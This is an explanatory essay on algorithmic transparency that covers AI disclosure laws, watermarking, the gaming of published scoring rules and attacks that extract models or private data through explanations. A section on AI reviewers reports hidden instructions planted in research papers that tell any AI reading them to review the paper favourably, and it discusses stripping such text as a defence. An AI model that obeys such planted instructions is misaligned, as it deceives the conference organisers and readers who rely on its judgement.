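Disclosure did lead to consequences in the Idaho lawsuit over care budgets. The plaintiffs obtained the state's formula, their experts found its faults, and a judge ruled against the state. Outsiders can sometimes uncover the information themselves. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) describes a Princeton project that measured how websites track their visitors. After the project exposed the tracking, some of the practices stopped and new privacy tools appeared.

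### Seeing without knowing

Disclosure often has no such effect. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* sets out ten limits of transparency, several of which explain why.

An organisation can publish so much that nobody finds the important part. Ananny and Crawford give the example of one that answers a request for records by printing all of them on hundreds of reams of paper. Published information also goes out of date, because many systems change constantly and even complete code and training data show only how a system worked at one moment.

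The public may not understand the information disclosed to them. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers could not identify the exact fault, although they had complete access to the system. A member of the public with the same access would have learned even less.

Exposing misconduct may have no consequences for the organisation responsible. Companies that trade in personal data have carried on despite years of criticism. Ananny and Crawford warn that people who see misconduct continue after its exposure may become more cynical.

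*SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based transparency tools, cites the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's argument that transparency can complement regulation but cannot replace it, because citizens lack the time and resources to analyse data about every organisation that affects them. The survey adds that publication can be especially valuable in countries where official auditors are corrupt, because people can then bypass them.

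### Scoring the developers

Specialists can read the disclosures on the public's behalf. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does this for *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Researchers from Stanford and other universities ask 100 questions about each company and award one point for each adequate public answer. The questions include how much energy the final training run used, whether outsiders can reproduce the company's risk tests, and how many people use its products.

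| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | Researchers searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers searched for the other six |

The rise in 2024 came largely from the change of method. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), companies used their reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. The public did learn more, but some answers were easy to give. For instance, several companies earned points by saying that they did not use human labour to create training data.

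The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers changed the questions, demanded more detail for some points and added four companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre behind the index, gives the newcomers' scores as 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. Without them, the average would have been

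(13 × 40.69 − 86) ÷ 9 ≈ 49

The newcomers therefore account for about half of the 17-point fall. Stricter questions probably explain some of the rest, but companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect how little effort a company put into answering.

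A high score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index does not show that a company behaves well. A developer earns the same point whether the energy use it discloses is high or low, and disclosing the amount of water used in training counts as much as disclosing the results of risk tests. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) also notes that the scores leave out anything a company tells only governments or business customers.

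The results suggest that companies disclose more when they sell mainly to businesses. The four that do earned about five times as many points as the others, on average, for information about data, computing and other inputs. Business customers can demand answers before signing a contract, which gives these companies a reason to provide them. Four companies are too few to establish that this is the reason, though, and one of them, IBM, may just value openness more than other companies do. The five largest American developers in the index all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these developers want to avoid a very low ranking but see little to gain from a high one.

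### Disclosure as public relations

The researchers behind the index have their own doubts about transparency. Bommasani and colleagues list five objections:

- Organisations often keep bad practices after disclosing them, unless the public or the government puts pressure on them.
- A company can use talk of openness to distract people from its power and conduct, which critics call *transparency-washing*.
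- A company can publish whatever earns it credit instead of what people need to know.
- Disclosure can reduce privacy, for example by revealing whose data a developer used for training.
- Disclosure can help competitors and so weaken the incentive to innovate.

Accurate information can also leave everyone worse off when people compete for something scarce, such as space on a road.

Transparency-washing and selective publication both turn disclosure into public relations. Flyverbom (2016) describes transparency projects as "visibility management" because an organisation that discloses information about itself also influences what others see. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August risk report may have been accurate about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but its account was more reassuring than the estimate in the private version.

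Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* goes further and argues that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope" and hides the real political questions. That claim is too sweeping, because the Idaho plaintiffs could not have challenged the formula effectively without seeing it. But they demanded the information and chose what to examine, and the objection is more convincing when a company decides what to publish and how to present it. Lawmakers can limit that choice by specifying what companies must disclose.

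### The main disclosure laws in late 2026

Three laws now require AI companies to give the public certain information:

| Law | Who must disclose | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Developers and deployers | Notice that a person is dealing with AI; hidden marks in AI-made content; visible notices on deepfakes and some texts |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Developers of generative AI that is publicly accessible in California | Hidden marks in images, video and audio; a free tool for checking them |
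| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Safety policies and a report on each new model |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers must design systems to tell people when they are interacting directly with AI (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). An airline chatbot that identifies itself only when asked would generally break this rule. Developers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-made content, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

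Deployers must tell people when content is a *deepfake*, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that could pass for genuine. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt only if it has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*.

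About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to meet these duties. *Watermarking* (2026) points out that signing the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so regulators can still investigate a signatory.

California rewrote its AI Transparency Act on 30 September 2026, weeks after the original took effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the changes. The Act no longer exempts systems with a million or fewer monthly users. Developers must embed hidden marks that identify the system and when it made or altered the content. These marks must be extremely difficult to remove, and developers must offer a free tool that reads them.

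However, the new version no longer requires developers to offer users a visible label. Someone who sees a suspicious video has to know about the tool and use it, unless a platform reads the mark and displays a label. The Act also gives developers little reason to look for customers who disable the marks. A developer that learns a customer has disabled them has 72 hours to act, but no duty to investigate.

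California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state in confidence. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it lets companies redact trade secrets and security details. Readers can compare a company's conduct with its published promises, but they may not see the evidence behind its conclusions.

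### Labels that are often missing

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) studied labelling on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The researchers collected 10,722 recent posts on subjects such as elections and public health, and had experts examine 500 of them for deepfakes. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views, and only 33% of them carried a label from the platform.

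The researchers also uploaded content from ten popular AI tools, all of it carrying standard hidden marks. The platforms labelled only 61% of these uploads. They also commonly removed the marks after upload, so people who downloaded the content could no longer use them to check its origin.

These results are better than those of earlier audits, in which platforms applied fewer labels and relied more on users to declare AI content. But the results do not show how many companies are breaking Article 50, which puts duties on developers and deployers. The platforms' responsibility comes mainly from another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which includes labelling as one way to reduce risks but does not strictly require it. Article 50 also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, who may post many of the deepfakes.

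Incomplete labelling may mislead people about everything without a label. Suppose a social media feed contains 100 realistic videos, 30 of which are deepfakes, and the platform labels 10 of the 30. The share of deepfakes among the unlabelled videos is

20 ÷ 90 = 22%

Without any labels, a viewer would face a 30% chance that a given video was fake. With the current labels, more than one in five unlabelled videos are still fake, so a missing label is only weak evidence that a video is genuine. If the platform labelled 27 of the 30 deepfakes, only 3 of the 73 unlabelled videos, or about 4%, would be fake, and trusting unlabelled videos would be much safer.

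Studies suggest that labels on AI content can mislead viewers as well as help them. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labels helped people recognise AI content and resist misinformation. Other studies they cite found that labels can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI. A charity that labels an AI-made picture, as the rules require, could therefore lose credibility even if the figures it presents are accurate.

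Labels may also reduce a post's audience. In *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), a Cambridge researcher cites evidence that engagement drops significantly when people know AI made the content. This gives creators a reason to hide their use of AI, as it does professors and analysts, who were trusted less in earlier experiments when they disclosed theirs.

### A watermark that outsiders cannot check

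Marks in text are harder to verify than labels on videos. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would put a *watermark* in all the text they generate, and that users could not turn it off. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains how such a watermark works. When several next words are acceptable, the software slightly favours those that a secret key selects. The text reads normally, but a detector with the same key can count how often the favoured words appear. Over a long enough passage, the count shows whether the text probably came from the model.

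Many users objected to the watermark. Some said it would make the text worse, and others feared that it secretly identified them. Anthropic denied both claims. Nemecek and colleagues tested Google's published watermarking method, on which Anthropic based its own, using two openly available models. On ordinary prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random numbers used to generate the text. On programming tasks, it reduced correct answers by three percentage points for one model and had no measurable effect on the other. Detection in code was close to chance, because code often leaves little choice about the next word.

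These tests support Anthropic's assurance about ordinary text, but they cannot show how the company has set up the watermark in Claude. Outsiders would need matching samples of Claude's output with and without the watermark to test that.

The privacy dispute is even harder to settle. The published method puts no information about the user into the text. But a company that gave each customer a different key could identify the customer by finding the key that matched the text, and no outside test could detect this. Nemecek and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to examine how companies assign keys, and warn that without such checks, watermarking could become an empty formality for complying with rules.

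Even a reliable watermark detector would show only that Claude was involved in a text, not that Claude was the author. An essay that a student wrote and Claude edited can also carry the watermark, so a teacher who treats the watermark as proof of cheating could punish an honest student.

### Algorithms that governments use

Citizens usually cannot switch to another tax office or welfare agency, so they have a particular interest in knowing how governments use algorithms. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public algorithm registers in 2020. A register typically lists each system's purpose, the data it uses and a contact for questions.

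A register is only useful if agencies fill it in. The UK made a similar scheme compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but a parliamentary committee found that it contained only 33 records in January 2025. A system's absence from the list therefore didn't show that the government wasn't using it. Unlabelled videos present the same problem, except that a government can order its own departments to complete the list.

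Bulgaria's 2016 open-source law makes the code of government software public, except for ready-made products that agencies license from companies. The government has since set up a public repository for the code. Journalists and programmers can look for faults in it, but most citizens depend on someone else to do so. As Weller points out, open code may also reveal little about a machine-learning system without the data used to train it, and publishing that data could expose the people in it.

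Someone refused a benefit first needs to know that an algorithm was involved, which a register can show. An expert checking whether the algorithm followed the law needs the code, the data and the results. In Idaho, the faults were in the data and statistics behind the formula, and a short register entry would probably not have revealed them.

### Safety without full understanding

Weller would accept demanding tests and low accident rates in place of full transparency for driverless cars, and compares this with the safety tests used for aircraft autopilots. Requiring complete understanding of the cars before allowing them on the road could lead to more deaths if human drivers are more dangerous.

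Accident rates are hard to establish, however, because fatal crashes are rare. Suppose human drivers cause one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is a rounded figure close to the US average. If driverless cars were equally dangerous, the chance of seeing no fatal crash in 300 million miles would be

e⁻³ ≈ 5%

A fleet of self-driving cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before its developer could say with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers. A major software update could make some of that evidence obsolete. Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner, but a car that avoids minor collisions may still fail in rare, dangerous situations.

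Critics of relying on tests also reply that a test covers only the conditions it includes. The husky classifier would do well on any set of photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and a test course where everyone used crosswalks would not have revealed this. Millions of safe miles in a sunny city are weak evidence of safety on icy roads.

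Some understanding of a system helps testers choose which conditions to test. For example, someone who knows that driving software was designed to handle pedestrians only at crosswalks can test it with a dummy that crosses elsewhere. Testers don't need to understand the whole system, which supports Weller's view that complete transparency is unnecessary, but the value of some understanding is a reason to seek partial transparency.

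Weller's alternative also depends on another kind of disclosure, because the public can judge safety from tests and accident rates only if someone publishes them honestly and in enough detail. A carmaker that reports few crashes per million miles should also report where its cars drove, in what weather, with which software, and how often a human took over. Otherwise it could lower its accident rate by keeping the cars on easy roads.

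## When do people game a system whose rules they know?

People can raise their scores once they know what a system measures, just as a carmaker can lower its accident rate by choosing easy roads. Organisations often give this as their reason for keeping rules secret. According to Cofone and Strandburg, New York City's school officials keep parts of their admissions lottery secret partly because they fear parents would exploit the details.

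Gaming is a worry because most systems rely on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the quality that matters to the decision. The invented lender wants to know who will repay, but it can measure only income, years in the job and missed payments. An applicant who can raise their score without becoming more likely to repay may get a loan they should not have.

### Gaming, correcting errors and improving

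Cofone and Strandburg use *gaming* only for changes that get someone an undeserved result. They distinguish it from two other responses to a known rule, both of which improve decisions.

| Response | Loan example | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Someone who would default gets next year's bonus paid early, which inflates this year's income | A correct refusal becomes a wrong approval |
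| Correcting an error | Someone who would repay gets the bank to delete a payment it wrongly recorded as missed | A wrong refusal becomes a correct approval |
| Real improvement | Someone moves to a better-paid job and can now afford the loan | A correct refusal becomes a correct approval |

An act that would be gaming for one loan applicant can correct the formula's mistake about another. A nurse who recently changed hospitals loses points for having been in the job only a short time, even though nurses find work easily and this one would repay the loan. If the nurse's employer pays a bonus early and the score rises above 60, the lender makes a good loan that its formula would otherwise have refused.

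Cofone and Strandburg argue that publishing a rule leads to serious gaming only when four conditions are all met. The proxy must be loose enough to allow gaming. The published information must concern something people can change, and they must gain more from changing it than they lose. The change must also raise their score without making them more eligible. Most parts of the loan formula fail at least one of these conditions. Nobody can honestly undo a missed payment, and building up years in a job takes time. Income is the part most open to gaming, because employers and the self-employed have some freedom over when to pay it and how to record it.

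### What it costs to look good

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game with two moves. First, the decision-maker publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Then each person, knowing the rule, decides whether to change the features it measures. The paper's opening example is a finding that children with more books at home do better at school. If a school used this finding to choose pupils, parents could buy a large number of books and leave them unread.

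In the model, acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2. A person therefore makes the change if

2 − cost of the change > 0

The decision-maker tries to get as many decisions as possible to match what people deserved before they changed anything.

Suppose that all applicants with an honest score of 60 or more would repay the invented lender, and that nobody below 60 would. Suppose also that a cosmetic rise of 10 points costs an applicant 1. The refused applicant, who scored 48, needs 12 more points. They cost 1.2 and bring a gain of 2, so gaming is worthwhile. Nobody will seek a rise of more than 20 points, because it would cost more than the gain. Someone who needs exactly 20 breaks even. Hardt and colleagues assume that such a person does nothing, but in the table they go ahead, which keeps the numbers round.

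| Honest score | Published cut-off of 60 | Published cut-off of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | Refused | Refused |
| 40 to 59 | Pays between 0.1 and 2 for an undeserved loan | Refused |
| 60 to 79 | Approved at no cost | Pays between 0.1 and 2 for a deserved loan |
| 80 or more | Approved at no cost | Approved at no cost |

With a cut-off of 80, the lender makes the right decision about everyone, but good borrowers with scores from 60 to 79 have to pay for approval they already deserved. If there are ten of them at each whole score, these 200 people pay an average of 1.05 each, or 210 in total, which is more than half of the 400 that approval is worth to them.

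The higher cut-off also works this well only if everyone faces the same costs. Each 10 points might cost an applicant with a helpful employer only 0.5, so they could raise their score by 40 and pass with an honest score of 40. Another applicant, for whom each 10 points costs 2, could raise theirs by only 10. The lender would refuse this second applicant at an honest score of 65, even though they would repay.

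In a simulation in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), a model's accuracy fell from 81% when nobody changed anything to about 54% once people responded to it. Guessing would have achieved 50%. A model that correctly accounted for people's responses was about 80% accurate, but it used information about how hard each change was to make, which a real lender would have to estimate.

### A poverty score in Colombia

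Colombia's SISBEN system provides evidence from outside a simulation. From 1994, municipalities interviewed households in poorer neighbourhoods and used their answers to calculate a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the SISBEN records of about 18 million people.

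Some time after July 1997, the central government gave municipal officials the formula. From 1998, the records contain many more people just below the cut-off of 47 than just above it. Camacho and Conover applied the same formula to national household surveys, in which nobody had a reason to appear poor, and found no such difference.

Camacho and Conover also searched for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical. They found about 415,000 people in such families, 97% of whom had scores below the cut-off. One municipality recorded interviews with roughly 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day and gave them all a score of 31. Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, which cost around 7% of the health and social security budget.

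Most of this evidence suggests that officials gamed the system, rather than the households they scored. The 45,000 identical records had the same supervisor and the same data entry clerk. The break at 47 was also larger where mayoral elections were close, which suggests that politicians were using the benefits to win votes. Some families reportedly hid their belongings, but the main damage seems to have come from giving the formula to people who could alter the data and gained from doing so. A family that knew the formula but had no access to the computer could have done much less damage.

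The release of the formula may not have been the only cause. At first, many Colombians thought an interview was enough to qualify, and politicians arranged extra interviews before elections. As people learned they needed a low score, politicians had more reason to supply one. Some of the three million may have been poor people whom the formula had missed. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that the manipulation did some good in those cases.

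Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept its formula secret. Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found people manipulating this version too. Lopez (2020) writes in *Experimenting with Poverty*, a report for the digital rights group Fundación Karisma, that the national planning agency also refused to explain the formula of the fourth version, arguing that people might commit fraud by changing their information.

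The agency can also check people's answers against other records, and it planned to use at least 34 databases to do so. An earlier comparison with pension and health records flagged 653,000 cases in which people appeared to have high incomes or to be dead. Such checks make lying harder whether or not the formula is public, so the better they work, the weaker the argument for secrecy. People whose health care or pension depends on the score cannot find out how the agency calculates it.

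### Publishing a rule in Kenya

Several things changed at once in Colombia, but *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) isolated the effect of publishing the rules. Its experiment involved 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, where lenders commonly score people by how they use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app instead paid cash to people whose phone use resembled that of a certain type of person, such as a high earner.

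The researchers began by measuring how hard each habit was to change. For example, they offered some people 3 shillings for every text message they sent that week. People found it easier to change the number of texts they sent than the number of calls they made, and easier to change outgoing messages and calls than incoming ones.

The researchers then built standard rules, which used the habits that best predicted a given characteristic, and robust rules, which gave less weight to habits that people could easily change. To detect high earners, who tend to send fewer texts, the standard rule deducted about 0.4 US cents for each text sent and the robust rule about 0.1.

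In some weeks, participants learned only that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. In other weeks, they also saw the rule and a calculator for their reward. The table shows the typical error in the payments, averaged over rules for income, intelligence and phone activity.

| | Rule kept secret | Rule published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $4.00 | $4.93 |
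| Robust rule | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that transparency need not raise error by more than about 8%, because a decision-maker could switch from a secret standard rule, with an error of $4.00, to a published robust one, with an error of $4.31. The robust rule also had the lower error when both were secret, and publishing it raised its error by 13%, so the 8% figure slightly understates the effect of publication.

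The changes in individual behaviour were less clear. People who knew only that they should resemble a high earner tended to do the opposite of what the rule rewarded, making fewer calls and sending more texts. Those who saw the rule made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts than in ordinary weeks, but both changes could have been due to chance. People might also try harder to get a loan than they did for a reward of a few dollars.

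Even so, the experiment supports the idea behind the robust rule. A decision-maker can reduce gaming by relying on features that are hard to fake, and then has less to lose from publishing the rule. It is also risky to assume that everyone finds gaming equally hard, because people in the experiment at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to change their behaviour than people at the 10th.

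### Hidden instructions for AI reviewers

Language models have made it possible to game a system while knowing almost nothing about its rules. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions, in white or tiny type, told any AI reading the paper to review it favourably. A human reviewer would not notice them, but a language model would process them with the rest of the text.

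One professor defended the practice as a way to counter lazy reviewers who leave their work to AI, which many conferences forbid. If that were the only aim, the authors could have hidden a harmless instruction, such as to mention a particular word. That would have exposed AI use without improving the paper's chances.

Hiding a sentence in a paper takes almost no effort. In Hardt and colleagues' model, a higher cut-off would therefore not help, because a bad paper could pass it as easily as a good one. Keeping the reviewing criteria secret would not help either, because the authors only had to suspect that an AI would read the paper. Organisers can instead remove invisible text before giving the paper to an AI and have a person check the result.

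Job applicants face a similar temptation when software assesses them. *From Opacity to Transparency* presents the theory that explaining the software to applicants could reduce their stress but also encourage them to present themselves deceptively.

### Keeping applicants guessing

Secrecy can fail even where people need to know the rule to game the system. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. In Germany, campaigners collected people's credit data to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit agency Schufa.

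People who try to infer a rule may also get it wrong, which can harm both them and the decision-maker. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied a firm that designs its rule to withstand gaming but keeps it secret. They call the resulting increase in errors the *price of opacity*.

In the loan example, a small misunderstanding can have a large effect. The lender sets its cut-off at 80 because it expects good borrowers with scores from 60 to 79 to raise them. Suppose it hides the cut-off, and applicants conclude from their friends' experiences that it is 78. Those below 78 raise their scores only to 78, and those at 78 or 79 do nothing. The lender refuses all of them, so a two-point mistake loses it every good borrower between 60 and 79. Guessing too high does less damage. If applicants believe the cut-off is 82, only those at 60 and 61 give up.

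Ghalme and colleagues tested this with 20,222 real loan requests from the lending site Prosper, simulating how applicants would respond after seeing a limited number of other applicants' results. When applicants saw few results, keeping the rule secret raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points, and the lender turned away about half of the qualified applicants who would have succeeded under a published rule. Secrecy still raised the error rate by about 4 points when each applicant had seen more than 4,000 results.

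Secrecy favoured applicants with many well-informed contacts. In one simulated case, a lender would have approved an applicant if she had given her honest details. But nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she changed her details to avoid being refused too, and the lender turned her down.

These results are evidence against hiding a rule that depends on people knowing it, but not against secrecy in general. A lender that hides an ordinary cut-off of 60 may do well if applicants cannot work out what to change. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where the "price of opacity" was negative, meaning secrecy made the firm more accurate. Their test measured accuracy against the site's own risk scores, not against whether people repaid.

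In *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) use a mathematical model to compare a firm's results when it publishes its algorithm and when it keeps it secret. They identify a broad set of conditions under which the firm gains from publishing. Cofone and Strandburg cite the work as showing that publication can improve predictions even when gaming takes little effort.

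Publishing a rule can make it a better guide when the people a firm wants find it easier to respond to than others do. Suppose an employer announces that it gives extra points for a programming certificate that few people have bothered to get. A good programmer can earn it in a weekend, while a poor one would need three months. After the announcement, most applicants with the certificate will be good programmers, so it becomes a better guide to skill. Björkegren and colleagues saw the same effect in some of their simulations. If the certificate were easiest for people who could afford to pay someone else to take the test, publication would make it a worse guide.

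According to the researchers, most of whom worked at Carnegie Mellon University, the model describes hiring and leaves out other reasons for secrecy, such as privacy and competition.

### How good is the proxy?

Cofone and Strandburg propose judging whether an organisation's fear of gaming is credible by how often the proxy wrongly approves and wrongly refuses people.

A *high-quality* proxy rarely accepts people who lack the trait it stands for or rejects people who have it. It is usually hard to game, because people who lack the trait would have to work hard to fake it. Suppose a charity wants to hire people committed to community service. If it requires five years of volunteering for ten hours a week, few uncommitted people will put in the time just to get the job. Anyone could meet a requirement of ten hours in total, but that test would have been inaccurate even before people tried to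 game it.

An exception is a proxy that is accurate only by coincidence. For example, if the police know that only gang members use a certain building, entering it is excellent evidence of membership. Once the gang learns this, it can move elsewhere or invite outsiders to parties in the building.

A *low-quality* proxy wrongly accepts many people and wrongly refuses many others. People may find it easy to change their scores, but so many are wrongly refused that a change is about as likely to correct an error as to create one. Cofone and Strandburg therefore see little reason to keep such a proxy secret, and suspect that an organisation that wants to do so is hiding poor work.

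That leaves *moderate-quality* proxies, which are loose enough to game but accurate enough to be worth protecting. Cofone and Strandburg accept that secrecy is sometimes best for society if a better proxy would be too difficult or expensive to build. But the looseness also lets people correct errors, so Cofone and Strandburg want the organisation to explain why gaming would be more common than correction.

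An organisation's pattern of errors can show whether its stated concern about gaming is plausible. If it already approves many undeserving people, it has apparently not worried much about them, so a sudden concern about gaming is suspicious. The concern is more believable from an organisation that rarely approves undeserving people, although it may be refusing many deserving ones.

The invented lender is in this last position. In the audit example, it approved 58 people who did not repay, but refused an estimated 270 who would have. When it lent to a random sample of refused applicants, 75% of the younger ones and 50% of the older ones repaid. If a typical group of refused young applicants learned how to pass, the lender would correct three wrong refusals for every loan that was not repaid. For older applicants, it would correct one. However, the people who try hardest to raise their scores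 may not be typical. They could be the ones in the most financial trouble, and a few defaults can cost a lender more than many good loans earn.

### Who measures quality, and when?

The lender would normally measure the quality of its own proxy, and it has a reason to report medium quality, because a finding of high or low quality would undermine its argument for secrecy. It must also guess how many good borrowers it refuses, unless it runs a trial like the one in the audit example.

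Cofone and Strandburg anticipate much of this. They would require organisations to use the best available methods for estimating errors and to publish those methods. If an organisation cannot produce an estimate, they would treat that as a warning sign, and regulators could still compare approval rates between groups. They accept that separating high, moderate and low quality requires judgement, some of it political. A lender and a consumer group could therefore agree on the error rates and still disagree about what the lender may keep secret.

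An organisation usually measures a proxy's accuracy before it publishes the rule. Cofone and Strandburg treat proxies that are accurate by coincidence as a narrow exception, but machine learning is good at finding coincidences, such as the snow in the wolf photographs. Anyone who knew about the snow could have fooled that classifier by photographing a husky in snow. High accuracy on old data is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is hard to game, unless someone understands why the proxy is accurate.

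The Kenyan results also cast some doubt on the claim that gaming a poor proxy hardly matters. Phone habits explained only about 2% of the differences in people's incomes, yet the error of the standard income rule rose from $3.24 to $3.87 after its publication. Each figure is based on fewer than 100 weekly observations, so the increase may be partly due to chance.

An organisation can estimate this decay in advance. Björkegren and colleagues' method is to pay volunteers to change various habits without telling them which ones the rule uses. Asking experts is cheaper. The researchers asked 177 people, from economists to online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. On the whole, their predictions implied that habits cost less to change than they did, but the implied costs had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured ones, so the experts had a good idea of which habits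 were easiest to change.

Preparation matters because publication is hard to reverse. A lender cannot easily test a published rule on a few customers, since they may share it with everyone else. The lender could keep updating the rule as people adapt, but in Björkegren and colleagues' simulations this process sometimes took many rounds to settle or never settled. Each round may also take years, because the lender has to wait to find out who defaults.

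Colombia's records suggest that a break in the scores at the cut-off can give a faster warning. The break at 47 appeared within about a year of the formula's release, long before anyone could have measured the effect on poverty. A lender that publishes a cut-off of 60 can watch for an unusual number of applicants who score 60 or 61. It would then have to check their payslips and track their repayments, because some of these applicants would be honest people who had corrected an error or found a better job.

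## What do explanations reveal about private data and secret models?

An organisation that keeps its rule secret may still have to explain individual decisions, and each explanation reveals something about the model behind it. Attackers can use explanations in several ways:

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| *Model extraction* | How to build a working copy of the model | The developer or deployer, whose rivals can use the copy |
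| *Membership inference* | Whether a particular person's record was in the training data | That person |
| *Reconstruction of inputs* | The facts about a person that went into a decision | The person whose decision the explanation describes, even if their record was never in the training data |

### One report, three weights

Suppose the lender tells refused applicants how much a one-unit rise in each input alone would change the score. For income, years in the job and missed payments, the report would read (1, 5, −10), which are the formula's weights. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out that one exact report of this kind reveals every weight of any linear model, which is a model that multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results.

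A rival who saw only approvals and refusals would need more applications to work out the model. It could invent applicants with no missed payments and no time in the job, and search for the lowest income that passes, which is 60 thousand euros. If it knew that this income lay between 1 and 128 thousand, it could halve the range with each application and find the answer in seven. Two more searches, one for applicants with a year in the job and one for applicants with a missed payment, would give 55 and 70 thousand. After 21 applications, the rival would know that a year in the job adds 5 points and a missed payment subtracts 10. With the sensitivity report, it would need only seven applications, to find the cut-off.

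A list of contributions can reveal just as much. The refused applicant, who has 4 years in the job, can divide the reported +20 by 4 to get the weight of 5 per year. A colleague who knows the formula and finds the list (+38, +20, −10) on the office printer can work out the applicant's income, years in the job and missed payment.

The formula reveals almost nothing about who was in its training data, because its three adjustable numbers can hardly preserve the details of one borrower among thousands. Models with many more such numbers can memorise individual records.

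### Copying a more complex model

Most models are not linear, so an attacker has to train a copy to imitate them. Milli and colleagues did this with a neural network that recognised handwritten digits. A copy trained only on the network's labels needed 1,000 queries to reach 95% accuracy. When each query also returned the gradient, which shows how each pixel affected the output, 10 queries were enough. Smoothing the gradients, which makes saliency maps easier to read, gave the network practically no protection. For two larger networks trained on photographs, gradients cut the number of queries by a factor of about 10 instead of 100.

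Counting queries overstates the difference, because each gradient contains at least one number for each of a digit image's 784 pixels. Ten gradients therefore contain at least 7,840 numbers. The service that supplied them was hypothetical, and a company that gave customers only a few main reasons would reveal far less.

Counterfactual explanations are a more realistic source of information for copying a model, because applicants can use them. Each one gives an attacker an additional example that would receive the opposite decision. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, copied a small neural network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They made up profiles of people, obtained a prediction and a counterfactual for each, and trained the copy on both.

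After 1,000 queries, the attacker's copy of the model agreed with the original about 93% of the time. The attacker knew how common each value of each feature was, but not which values tended to occur together. When the attacker knew nothing about the population, agreement fell to about 85%. Agreement rose when the service gave each person several different counterfactuals. This variety also helps applicants, who can choose the change that suits them best.

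### How much does the explanation add?

Attackers can often learn something from predictions alone. The risk that comes from the explanation itself is therefore

added leakage = attacker's success with the explanation − attacker's success without it

The leakage that explanations add is the difference between what an attacker learns with them and without them, given the same background knowledge, method and number of queries. This measure comes from *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), which reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. The review finds that many studies do not isolate the added leakage, because they introduce a better attack method at the same time as the explanations.

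For example, one study in the review used explanations to choose which parts of an image to distort, then inferred whether the image was in the training data from how the model's confidence fell. The attack was very successful. But a version that distorted images without using explanations also did much better than older attacks, so part of the improvement came from the new distortion method itself.

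The census experiment has a different problem. Its comparison probably overstates what counterfactuals add, because the copy trained without them had apparently learned very little. Aïvodji and colleagues trained that copy on 8,059 predictions, and it agreed with the original only 81% of the time. It predicted people's actual incomes correctly in 76% of cases, about what a program would achieve by always predicting the lower income.

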